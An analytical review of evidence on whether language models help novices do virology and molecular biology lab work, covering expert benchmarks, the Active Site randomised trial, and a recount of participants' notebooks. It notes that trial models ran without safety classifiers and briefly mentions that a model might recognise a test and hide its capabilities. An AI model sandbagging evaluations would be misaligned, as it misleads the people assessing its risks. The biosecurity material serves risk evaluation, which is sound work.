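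| Test | Form | Expert scores | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, full set | Select all correct statements | 22.1% average | 43.8% (o3, 2025); 52.0% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| Revised version, text-only questions | Select all correct statements | 21.1% | 56.4% (best open-weight model, 2026) |
| Gryphon and OpenAI's tacit knowledge set | Multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% consensus | Above 63%, none above 80% (2025) |
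| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 42% median; 54% consensus | All below 42% (2025) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | All below 36.4% (2025) |

In 2025, models beat strong experts at choosing the cause of a problem from a list, but lost to them when the models had to think of the cause themselves. The questions without a list used unpublished protocols, but the lack of options probably explains part of the difference, because the same models also did badly on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published protocols. This matters because people working in a laboratory don't get a list of possible causes that includes the right one.

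These short-answer tests are still simpler than real troubleshooting, because the question writer knows the cause and describes a result to fit it. In a real failure, several things may be wrong at once, and there may be no known answer. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), from the laboratory software company Benchling, takes its questions from changes that scientists made to published protocols rather than from invented mistakes, according to *K-Bench* (2026). This is closer to adapting a procedure to a new setting, which Jia and colleagues count among the slower skills to learn. But a scientist may have changed a step out of habit or convenience, so the change isn't necessarily an improvement. The method also misses adjustments that nobody wrote down.

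### What a right answer shows

A virologist who writes a troubleshooting question turns weak tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The answer key might explain why a certain step tends to fail, which perhaps only a few dozen people knew before. Such a benchmark can only contain know-how that somebody managed to put into words. High scores are therefore good evidence that models can supply weak tacit knowledge, but they are no evidence about skills that the question writers have and couldn't describe.

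Harry Collins's distinction between contributory and interactional expertise fits these tests well. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the work as a practitioner would. People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time talking with practitioners, as Collins did while studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In one experiment, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and other physicists in the field could not reliably tell whose answers were whose, even though Collins could not have done their job.

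A troubleshooting benchmark is much like the test that Collins passed. A model that does well has shown something like interactional expertise, at least on the topics in the questions. This expertise is very useful to somebody who already has the manual skills, because a colleague who can only talk about an experiment can still give good advice about it. Its value to a complete beginner depends on whether the beginner can acquire those skills.

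A text question can test whether a model can identify the cause of a failure from its symptoms. Suppose a beginner's loaf of bread comes out flat. A benchmark question might say that the dough doubled in size, the baker shaped it and left it in a warm kitchen for three hours, a fingertip then left a dent that didn't spring back, and the loaf sank in the oven. The right answer is that the dough rose for too long after shaping.

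But to write the question, somebody had to press the dough, notice the dent and realise that it was worth mentioning. A beginner might write only "my bread is flat", which could have half a dozen causes. If all six are equally likely and the beginner tries one fix per loaf, finding the right one takes 3.5 loaves on average, compared with 1.5 if the fuller description narrows the causes to two. Even then, knowing that the dough rose for too long doesn't give the beginner a feel for when the next batch is ready.

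A chatbot could also ask the beginner to press the dough and report what happens. That would teach the beginner some of what to notice through text, though not how to shape the dough. A model can't do this when the question already contains every relevant detail, so these benchmarks may understate how much a back-and-forth conversation can help.

Questions with images test a little more of the practical skill. About two-thirds of the original Virology Capabilities Test requires people to interpret a picture, and learning to see what matters in a picture is partly a visual skill. The test still leaves out preparing the sample and photographing the right thing at the right moment, because someone has already done both. Text-only results leave out the interpretation too. *Beam Model Technical Report* had to drop 172 of the 279 questions in the revised test because its results were text-only.

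### Expert questions and novice users

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. They accept that uplift for amateurs is more credible when a model beats experts on the test. They find low scores on this type of test reassuring, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from high ones, because benchmarks nearly always leave out some of the complications of real work.

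One reason for doubt is that experts wrote the questions, and a novice may not know enough to ask them. SecureBio concedes that this is partly true, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where they would normally need an expert. It adds that the test covers the problems virologists think people are most likely to fail at without experienced guidance.

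That reply is convincing only for people who can already do routine work, because they know when something has gone wrong and can describe it in enough detail for a model to diagnose. A beginner may not notice a failure until several steps later.

The experts average 22% on questions in their own field, yet they run virology experiments for a living. They can ask colleagues for help and repeat an experiment until it works. So a high score is clearly not necessary for success in the laboratory, and nobody has shown that it is sufficient. A model that scores 52% isn't more than twice as good at virology as an expert who scores 22%, because the test covers only one of the things virologists do.

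SecureBio also asked some of the participating virologists whether a model this good would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains. Their opinion is some evidence, since they know what takes up their time, but it was only a forecast, because none of them was using a language model at work.

### The case for using benchmarks anyway

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts most of these criticisms. It calls the link between benchmark scores and potential harm "poorly understood" and says laboratory uplift studies give more convincing evidence. It defends benchmarks mainly on cost. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory study with enough participants costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year, while developers release new models every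 few months.

Benchmarks also let readers compare models in ways that the trials of written plans don't. Each model gets the same questions under the same conditions, and SecureBio now publishes scores in one place, covering nine companies and more than three years.

SecureBio compares benchmarks to laboratory tests of a new drug, which come between theory and trials in patients. The comparison is a good one, but it is also a reason to be careful with high scores, because many compounds that work in a dish fail in patients. Drug researchers can at least check which laboratory results predicted success in later trials. SecureBio proposes a similar approach called "correlates of uplift". Researchers would identify where models helped or failed people in a laboratory study, find benchmark questions that test the same thing, and use those questions to estimate the uplift from newer models.

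Laboratory trials could test whether higher benchmark scores go with greater uplift, but this needs more data than anyone has. SecureBio thinks only one trial so far has been large enough, and one trial can't establish the relationship. Until there are several, a benchmark can show that one model contains more knowledge than another, but not how much more a person could do with that model.

### What a low score rules out

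SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule capabilities out. If a model does badly despite serious efforts to get the best from it, we can be more confident that it poses no corresponding risk. SecureBio adds that this inference depends on how hard the testers tried. Like OpenAI, it considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the testers' effort matters. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model could give substantial help, and that a model which couldn't would fail the test 90% of the time. Then

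$$P(\text{help} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.3 \times m}{0.3 \times m + 0.7 \times 0.9}$$

where *m* is the chance that a capable model fails. If good testing keeps *m* at 5%, a failure lowers the probability of substantial help from 30% to about 2%. If *m* is 40%, the probability is still 16%, which is hardly a clean bill of health.

Capable models can score poorly for mundane reasons. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, although it did very well on those it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would have made it seem to know almost nothing. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that some models copied a stray symbol from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. Its scores were corrected for this, but other evaluations might miss such an error.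 Models may also do better with search tools or extra training, and SecureBio warns that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

Even a genuine failure rules out only the kind of help that the test covers. SecureBio removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, so the Virology Capabilities Test provides little evidence about whether a model can help with easier problems. A model could score zero on it and still save a beginner weeks by finding and explaining published material. WMDP covers more of the basics, but a user can make up for the facts a low-scoring model lacks by giving it documents to read.

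The argument from low scores mostly no longer applies to the leading models, because they no longer get low scores on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests. Even on World Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge with free-form answers, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, while 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with a doctorate. Low scores are still useful for ruling out small models and for checking whether a developer has removed hazardous knowledge from a larger one. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly for this second use.

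## Trials in which novices work in a laboratory

Only one published trial has been large enough to provide much evidence on whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran it at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and published the results in February 2026. Participants could succeed only by producing physical samples, which makes the trial the most direct test so far of the claim that gains on written tests disappear in the laboratory.

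### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The median participant scored 3 or 4 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and language models.

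Participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The core tasks were growing cells, cloning and producing the virus, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

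Participants received no laboratory training except in safety. The researchers blocked email and messaging, let them read online forums but not post on them, and banned study outside the sessions. These rules make the trial better evidence than the iGEM competition of how well novices learn without a supervisor.

The group with model access could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. At the start, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

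Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers with no role in the design or analysis collected the samples under code numbers, and staff tested samples from both groups in mixed batches. Instruments then measured whether each sample met the criteria. The blinding was better than in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, where graders could have told from long answers which participants had used the model.

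Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome and test before participants started, but changed some details later. For example, they lowered the threshold for success in virus production fivefold because they had supplied too little material for people to reach the original one. They made this change after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group, so it couldn't have been designed to favour either group. The success rates still depend partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

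### Results

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, which gives a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62; P = 0.759). The table shows the results for each task.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
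| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The strongest sign of help is in cell culture, though the difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, one-sided). Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). Leaving people out after random assignment can make groups less comparable, but this probably had little effect here because the groups lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12).

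Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that models did improve performance in cell culture. That claim is a little stronger than their main analysis supports. They tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, so even if models had no effect on any task, they would have about a 19% chance of finding at least one significant result (if the tests were independent). Cell culture stands out partly because it had the best result of the four, so a repeat of the trial might well find a smaller gain.

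The researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) On the same assumptions, there is about an 85% chance that language models help at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one, but it makes much better use of the data than counting nine finishers.

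They also divided every task except liquid handling into steps, and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the group with models. The exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step has also completed the first four, so if a few more people with models start a task, their group can stay ahead at every later step. Marcus also treated related results as independent when he compared five tasks done by the same 50 experts to five coin tosses.

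A separate analysis of how far people progressed avoids this problem by giving each person one result per task. In that analysis, the probability that models helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence of some help, but much weaker than 21 wins out of 22 would be if the 22 results were independent.

The researchers had also chosen one intermediate milestone per task before the trial, and these results are a little less favourable to the models. The group with models did better on three of the four milestones after liquid handling, though not significantly, and the groups were level on the fourth, in virus production. In that task, 14 people with models met the final criterion but only 10 met the supposedly easier milestone, so at least four succeeded without meeting it.

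### How a null result and signs of help can both be right

Models slightly reduced success in the main result but increased it by 40% in the pooled estimate. These findings conflict less than it seems, because the main result depends on nine people. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead.

If models multiplied the chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.4, from 6.6% to about 9.2%, we would expect five finishers without models and seven with them. Chance variation in each group is about as large as this gap, so the group with models would still have fewer finishers roughly one time in five. The main result is therefore only weak evidence against a modest benefit.

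Estimates for the individual tasks are more precise because success and failure are both common on some of them. But these tasks are less relevant to the main question, because somebody who grows cells and then fails at cloning hasn't produced a virus. If nearly everyone gets stuck at the same later step, models could help a lot with the earlier tasks without changing the final outcome. In this trial, only 26 of the 153 participants succeeded at cloning, so at most 26 could have finished the core tasks.

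Active Site explains the low completion rate by noting that the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for the three tasks. This is true if each chance is conditional on success at the others. Multiplying the three rates in the table gives about one expected finisher in each group, or two at most, but four and five people finished. People who succeeded at one task were much more likely than average to succeed at another. This is partly because participants could try virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, but differences in ability probably matter too. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had almost twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Previous experience of biology or language models made no clear difference.

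The rule about attempting virus production also affects how we should read that row of the table, because people with models were more likely to qualify for the task. Among those who had succeeded at cell culture, 26% with models and 21% without went on to produce the virus. About half of the apparent 1.5-fold gain in virus production therefore came from the earlier gain in cell culture, and shouldn't be counted as a second, independent gain.

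### Why the trial had too little power

Hong and colleagues planned for a much higher success rate than they observed. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would finish the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% statistical power. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting competitions) predicted rates of 12% and 27%. The next table compares the planning assumptions with the results.

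| Core task | Assumed, without → with models | Observed, without → with models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% → 58% | 55.3% → 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% → 85.5% | 18.4% → 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% → 63% | 11.8% → 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% → 40.4% | 6.6% → 5.2% |

The researchers calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would probably have missed the effect if models had nearly doubled the chance of success. A trial with these completion rates would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1.4-fold gain suggested by the pooled estimate.

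The trial still rules out gains in the completion rate as large as people expected. The forecasters had predicted a gain of 15 percentage points and the planners had assumed nearly 22, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9. As a ratio, the forecast was a 2.25-fold increase, which is within the confidence interval for the risk ratio because that interval extends to 2.62. The forecasters were therefore clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with a model's help, but they may have been right about how much the model multiplied people's chances.

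Which of these matters more depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That seems reasonable, given how badly both groups did. But it would be a mistake to lower the estimates to what they would be if models had no effect.

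Righetti also values the trial for measuring how well novices do on their own, which had been a major point of disagreement. The completion rate without models was 6.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 15%. The estimate is imprecise, but there was none before the trial.

### Cell culture and the tacit-knowledge barrier

More than half of the novices working without language models learned to grow human cells and keep them alive over several generations. Hong and colleagues call this rate much higher than anticipated, because people usually learn the technique from a mentor. The work requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit knowledge. But the result can't have surprised everyone, since the trial's own planners had assumed a rate of 53%.

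The result counts against the view that nobody can learn this kind of skill without a teacher. The median participant without models needed about three days to pass the liquid-handling test and 45 days to succeed at cell culture. Jia and colleagues had estimated that learning to pipette without supervision takes weeks, which was, if anything, too pessimistic. Their estimate that running a whole procedure takes weeks to months fits the cell culture result well. The student in the *Book review* who failed to grow cells after five months was evidently less lucky than most, or had a harder version of the task.

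Both groups could watch videos, so we shouldn't conclude that these people acquired the skill from text alone. A video can show what a healthy culture looks like or how an experienced person holds a flask, so it may convey some somatic knowledge that a written protocol leaves out. Many participants had also handled a pipette before, and their average score on the reasoning test was about 115, where the population average is 100. A less able group would probably have taken longer.

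If the critics are right, models should help most with tasks that depend on explicit knowledge and least with those that depend on manual skill. The trial's planners seem to have expected something similar, since they assumed a gain of 27 percentage points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture. Instead, the trial found a gain of 13.6 points in cell culture and a loss of 2.8 in cloning. Cloning required people to choose the right DNA fragments and materials from a list, which is largely a problem of information, but Hong and colleagues report that models often got these details wrong.

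This reversal could be partly chance, but it suggests that the amount of tacit knowledge a task requires may not reliably predict whether a model can help with it. Many instructions for growing cells have been published, and a reader who follows roughly correct advice can improve by trying again. The cloning task required an exact match to a target sequence, so one wrong detail meant failure, even though everything the participants needed to know could have been written down.

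The trial also bears on the simple model in which success requires making a correct plan and then carrying it out. If language models improved only people's plans, the ratio between the two groups' success rates would be the same in the laboratory as on paper. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices using models from the same period were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks, but this is an odds ratio, so the ratio between the success rates is somewhat lower. The pooled laboratory estimate is 1.4, and the upper end of its credible interval is 2.62. Tacit knowledge isn't the only possible reason for the smaller gain. Bad advice during the work may have cancelled part of the benefit. People with only the internet also had eight weeks to find a good protocol, instead of an hour or so to answer a question, so they may have needed less help with planning.

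### How the trial's limits could bias the estimate

Most of the trial's limitations made success easier than it would be for someone acting alone, so a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus should be a good deal lower than the completion rate of 5% to 7%. Their effect on the estimate of uplift is harder to judge, because they changed the conditions for both groups.

The researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a working laboratory themselves. If models would also have helped people set up a laboratory and obtain materials, the trial understates their total effect. If most people would fail at this stage with or without a model, the trial overstates how many more people would succeed with one, although the ratio between the groups' success rates could stay the same.

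The tasks were also separate. For example, participants made the virus from DNA that the researchers provided, so mistakes in cloning did not ruin the next stage. This raised success rates in both groups. It could also have hidden some uplift, because gains at successive stages multiply. If a language model made each of three stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. But this trial shows no sign of compounding. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, and language models may be of little use for linking the stages.

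The beginners in the trial had only eight weeks and could work only four hours a day. These limits lowered success rates, but their effect on uplift probably differs between tasks. In cell culture, the median participant succeeded after 31 days with models and 45 without. Many people in the group without models would probably have succeeded if the trial had gone on, so the deadline may have made the eventual benefit of models look too large. In the harder tasks, the group with models reached more of the intermediate steps but rarely finished. With more time, they might have finished more often than the group without models, in which case the deadline made the benefit look too small.

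The virus was harmless, and Active Site notes that it is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. Success rates would presumably be lower with a more difficult virus. Uplift could rise or fall, because people would have more problems to ask a model about, but the model would also get more of them wrong.

The trial used no safety classifiers, so it probably overstates how much an ordinary commercial product could help somebody with dangerous work, which the product's safeguards might block. The trial's conditions are more realistic for somebody who gets past the safeguards or uses a model without any.

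In his post for METR, Righetti emphasises that the trial might understate the danger because it measured what participants managed to get out of the models, and many were slow to learn how to use them well. For instance, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. A determined attacker might put in more effort, and other companies may build tools that make the same models easier to use. But the participants also had some advantages over an attacker, because they were paid by the hour, could work openly and had safety staff nearby.

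Because the trial tested older models, it very probably understates what current models would add, though nobody can say by how much. Righetti counts four new frontier models that appeared while the trial was running, and leading models have improved substantially since. The direction of bias is less clear for the trial's other limitations.

### Smaller laboratory studies

Only small pilots preceded the Active Site trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. Participants had two attempts to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

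On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to o1 about one time in four. After two attempts, four people with o1 had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the total for the group without o1 as three, but their account of the individual attempts adds up to only two. They say the study was too small for statistically significant results.

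An expert also offered help whenever participants got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This let the researchers watch everyone attempt more of the procedure, but it probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because people without o1 had another source of advice. So we can't tell from the result how well either group would have done without expert help.

The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and sound, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Its instructions lacked local knowledge, since they roughly fit machines of that kind but not the one in front of the user. The problem seemed to go away with o1, though participants complained that reading its long answers slowed the work.

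Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies use a task that almost nobody can complete without a model. Active Site's results show how this can weaken a randomised trial. With about 77 people per group, the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 is around one in three when 6.6% of the control group succeed, but about two in three when half of them do. A very hard task therefore works well only if the model is expected to have a very large effect.

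Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic protocols. It found no evidence of uplift from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested. But because the tasks were so easy, the pilot provided little evidence about uplift, and it didn't test whether novices could manage a longer and more difficult sequence. Active Site's results suggest that they mostly can't, at least in eight weeks.

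Anthropic then helped pay for a larger laboratory study, the Active Site trial, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was one of the trial's funders. AI companies have an interest in the outcome of such research. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and registering the main test early left little room to adjust the headline result. The advisory board also included Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that threat assessments neglect tacit knowledge.

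The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives a more worrying account of its own laboratory studies. It reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. But it doesn't give sample sizes, success rates, or results for novices without a model, so the novices' success is consistent with large uplift or with none. In Active Site's study, about as many participants succeeded at hard tasks without a model as with one.

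The link between heavier use of models and success is also hard to interpret. More persistent people may both ask more questions and do better, and people who get further into an experiment have more to ask about. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not clearly predict success at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link.

In the report, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The UK AI Security Institute checked some model-written protocols in a laboratory and found they could work. This is good evidence that a high score can correspond to a usable plan, but it doesn't show that the non-experts could have carried out the plans.

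The Institute says it hopes to publish more of its laboratory results. As of early October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using models released that year, or to have measured uplift for trained biologists. The lack of trials with trained biologists may matter more, because trained people can probably make better use of a model's advice.

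## Why the novices failed: evidence from transcripts and notebooks

Of the 77 people who had language models in the Active Site trial, 73 failed to complete the core tasks. They may have lacked the manual skill to carry out good advice, the models may have given them bad advice, or they may have used the models badly. What we should expect from newer models depends on which of these mattered most. A model that knows more biology won't help much if beginners can't do the physical work, but it could help a lot if the 2025 models gave wrong answers. If people used the models badly, uplift could rise with practice even if the models stayed the same.

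A failed sample doesn't show which of these happened. But participants kept laboratory notebooks, and the researchers surveyed them during the trial and recorded their searches and conversations with models.

### How people used the models

People with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) over the eight weeks.

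Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, which is the most obvious sign of poor use. A photograph of a cell culture can give a model information that a beginner doesn't know how to describe, so these people may have passed up useful help. They knew they could upload images, because the course before the trial included exercises with image tools. The figure may be too high, though, because Hong and colleagues could count only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models. Their data from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use, did not include uploaded files. Righetti also says in his post for METR that we will probably need more data to know whether uploading images helps.

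If people failed because they used the models too little, heavier users should have done better. Hong and colleagues tested this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. People whose use was one standard deviation above average had 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The same comparison for image uploads gave 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Neither result is statistically significant, and the first is compatible with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit.

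These results are even weaker evidence of how well people used the models. People who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit, and a precise question can use as many tokens as a vague one. Participants also got step-by-step instructions for cell culture without much trouble. In molecular cloning, the model had to analyse DNA sequences, so one prompt with all the relevant information might have helped more than a hundred without it. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models effectively may take more prompting skill than a four-hour course can teach.

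### Videos, manual skill and trust

In exit surveys, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique, or how to judge the health of cells by eye, more easily from a demonstration than from text. This fits the view that manual skill was the main obstacle. But the comparison slightly favors YouTube, because people with access to several models could divide their votes between them. For example, if 30% of people had named YouTube and 60% had named a model, split evenly among three models, YouTube would still have come first.

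People who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.45 per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.18). The link was stronger among people without models (1.62) than among people with them (1.08). We would expect this if models partly replaced videos, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Since both groups had YouTube, the people without models already had a good source of help with manual technique, which would have left the models less to add.

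The liquid-handling test is the most purely manual of the five tasks, so if models can't help with manual skill, they should have made the least difference there. Nearly as many people passed without models as with them, but the median person with models passed after about two days instead of three, and needed five attempts instead of eight. This difference is only suggestive, because one analysis of the timings found it significant and another did not. If it is real, some of the manual technique beginners need can be put into words, or models can at least help them practise more efficiently.

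Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, so Hong and colleagues attribute the first group's loss of trust to the models' limitations rather than to the difficulty of the work.

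That is plausible, but trust is a poor measure of how much the models helped. People without a model could only imagine its advice, and people with models came to trust them less even though they did better at cell culture than the group without. Falling trust also doesn't show whether the problem was bad advice or poor manual skill, since someone who follows good instructions clumsily may well blame the instructions.

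### A recount of one planning step

To separate planning from manual skill, researchers need a step where they can check the plan directly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined one such step for SecureBio and RAND, using the trial's transcripts, notebooks and other records. Before starting the laboratory work in the cloning task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them. This step is entirely computational, so poor manual skill can't explain a wrong choice. Rodriguez and colleagues expected models to choose correctly if given enough information, and could check participants' choices against their notebooks.

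In the original trial data, 60 of the 77 people with access to language models requested materials for this task, and the researchers coded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 people succeeded, so by that count 44 had chosen correctly and then failed. This made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main problem.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces that included the right ones, and may not have known which ones were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. By this measure, 33 people had chosen the right pieces. Four of them had used the wrong method, leaving 29 with a plan that could have worked.

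| People with models | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose wrongly | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those who chose correctly | 21% | 41% |

The original coding correctly recorded that people had requested the materials they needed, but this isn't evidence that they knew how to use them. The same problem could affect the trial's finding that people with models were ahead at 21 of 22 steps, because requesting the correct materials was one of those steps. If people with models tended to order more items, they could have led at that step without planning any better.

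Rodriguez and colleagues are not neutral in this debate. One of them, Mak, had argued nine days earlier, in an essay with Jia and colleagues, that laboratory inexperience is a weak security barrier. But anyone with access to the notebooks could check the recount, and it depends much less on the researchers' opinions than an estimate of how long a skill takes to learn does.

### Advice errors and execution errors

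The recount supplies numbers for the model in which success requires a correct plan and then its execution. For the cloning task,

$$\frac{29}{77} \times \frac{12}{29} = \frac{12}{77}$$

or about 38% × 41% = 16%. The original coding gives 73% × 21%, which is also 16%. The overall success rate is the same in both cases, but the recount makes planning a much larger part of the problem and execution a smaller part.

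If all 77 people had had a correct plan and 41% had executed it, about 32 would have succeeded instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain why the trial found so little uplift.

The figure of 32 is probably too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, and so better at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory even with the right plan, and say only that the execution rate "could be as high as 41%". Another 17 people, some of whom had left the trial early, never requested any materials, and better advice about which pieces to use might not have helped them. The next table shows how much these assumptions matter.

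| If everyone had received a correct plan | Expected successes out of 77 |
|---|---|
| The other 48 execute it as well as the original 29 did | 32 |
| The 17 who never requested materials still fail; the other 31 do as well as the 29 | 25 |
| All 48 do half as well as the 29 | 22 |
| The 17 still fail, and the other 31 do half as well | 18 |
| All 48 still fail | 12 |

Even the 41% is uncertain. It comes from 29 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. It also depends on classifying people by their last attempt. Suppose somebody chose the correct pieces at first, made a mistake in the laboratory, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to different pieces. The recount would classify this person as having chosen wrongly, although the original problem was execution. Removing such people from the group with a correct plan makes the execution rate look too high.

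The 41% could also be too low. Some of the 29 may have found the right plan only towards the end of the trial, after weeks of trying wrong ones. With good advice from the start, they would have had more attempts at the laboratory work. So 41% is a reasonable upper-end guess but not a strict maximum.

Even this generous figure is well below the success rates the trial's planners had assumed for cloning, with or without models. Perfect advice on this one step would not have closed that gap, so the rest of the task was also harder for beginners than the planners expected.

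### What the comparison group adds

These numbers cover only people who had models. They help explain why so many of those people failed, but uplift depends on how they did compared with people who had no models. Of the 76 people without models, 14 succeeded at cloning, slightly more than the 12 of 77 who had them.

Two quite different explanations fit the comparison group's result. If people without models executed correct plans at the same 41% rate, about 34 of them must have had one, compared with 29 in the group with models. The models would then have made planning slightly worse. If the two groups were instead equally likely to have a correct plan, about 49% of the people without models who had one must have executed it successfully. The models would then have made no difference to planning, but their users would have done slightly worse at the laboratory work. All these gaps are small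 enough to be chance. Recounting the notebooks of people without models in the same way would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

The comparison group's results also limit how much uplift the models' mistakes on this step could have hidden. If perfect advice had produced 32 successes, people with models would have been about 2.2 times as likely to succeed at cloning as people without them. If it had produced 18, they would have been only about 1.3 times as likely.

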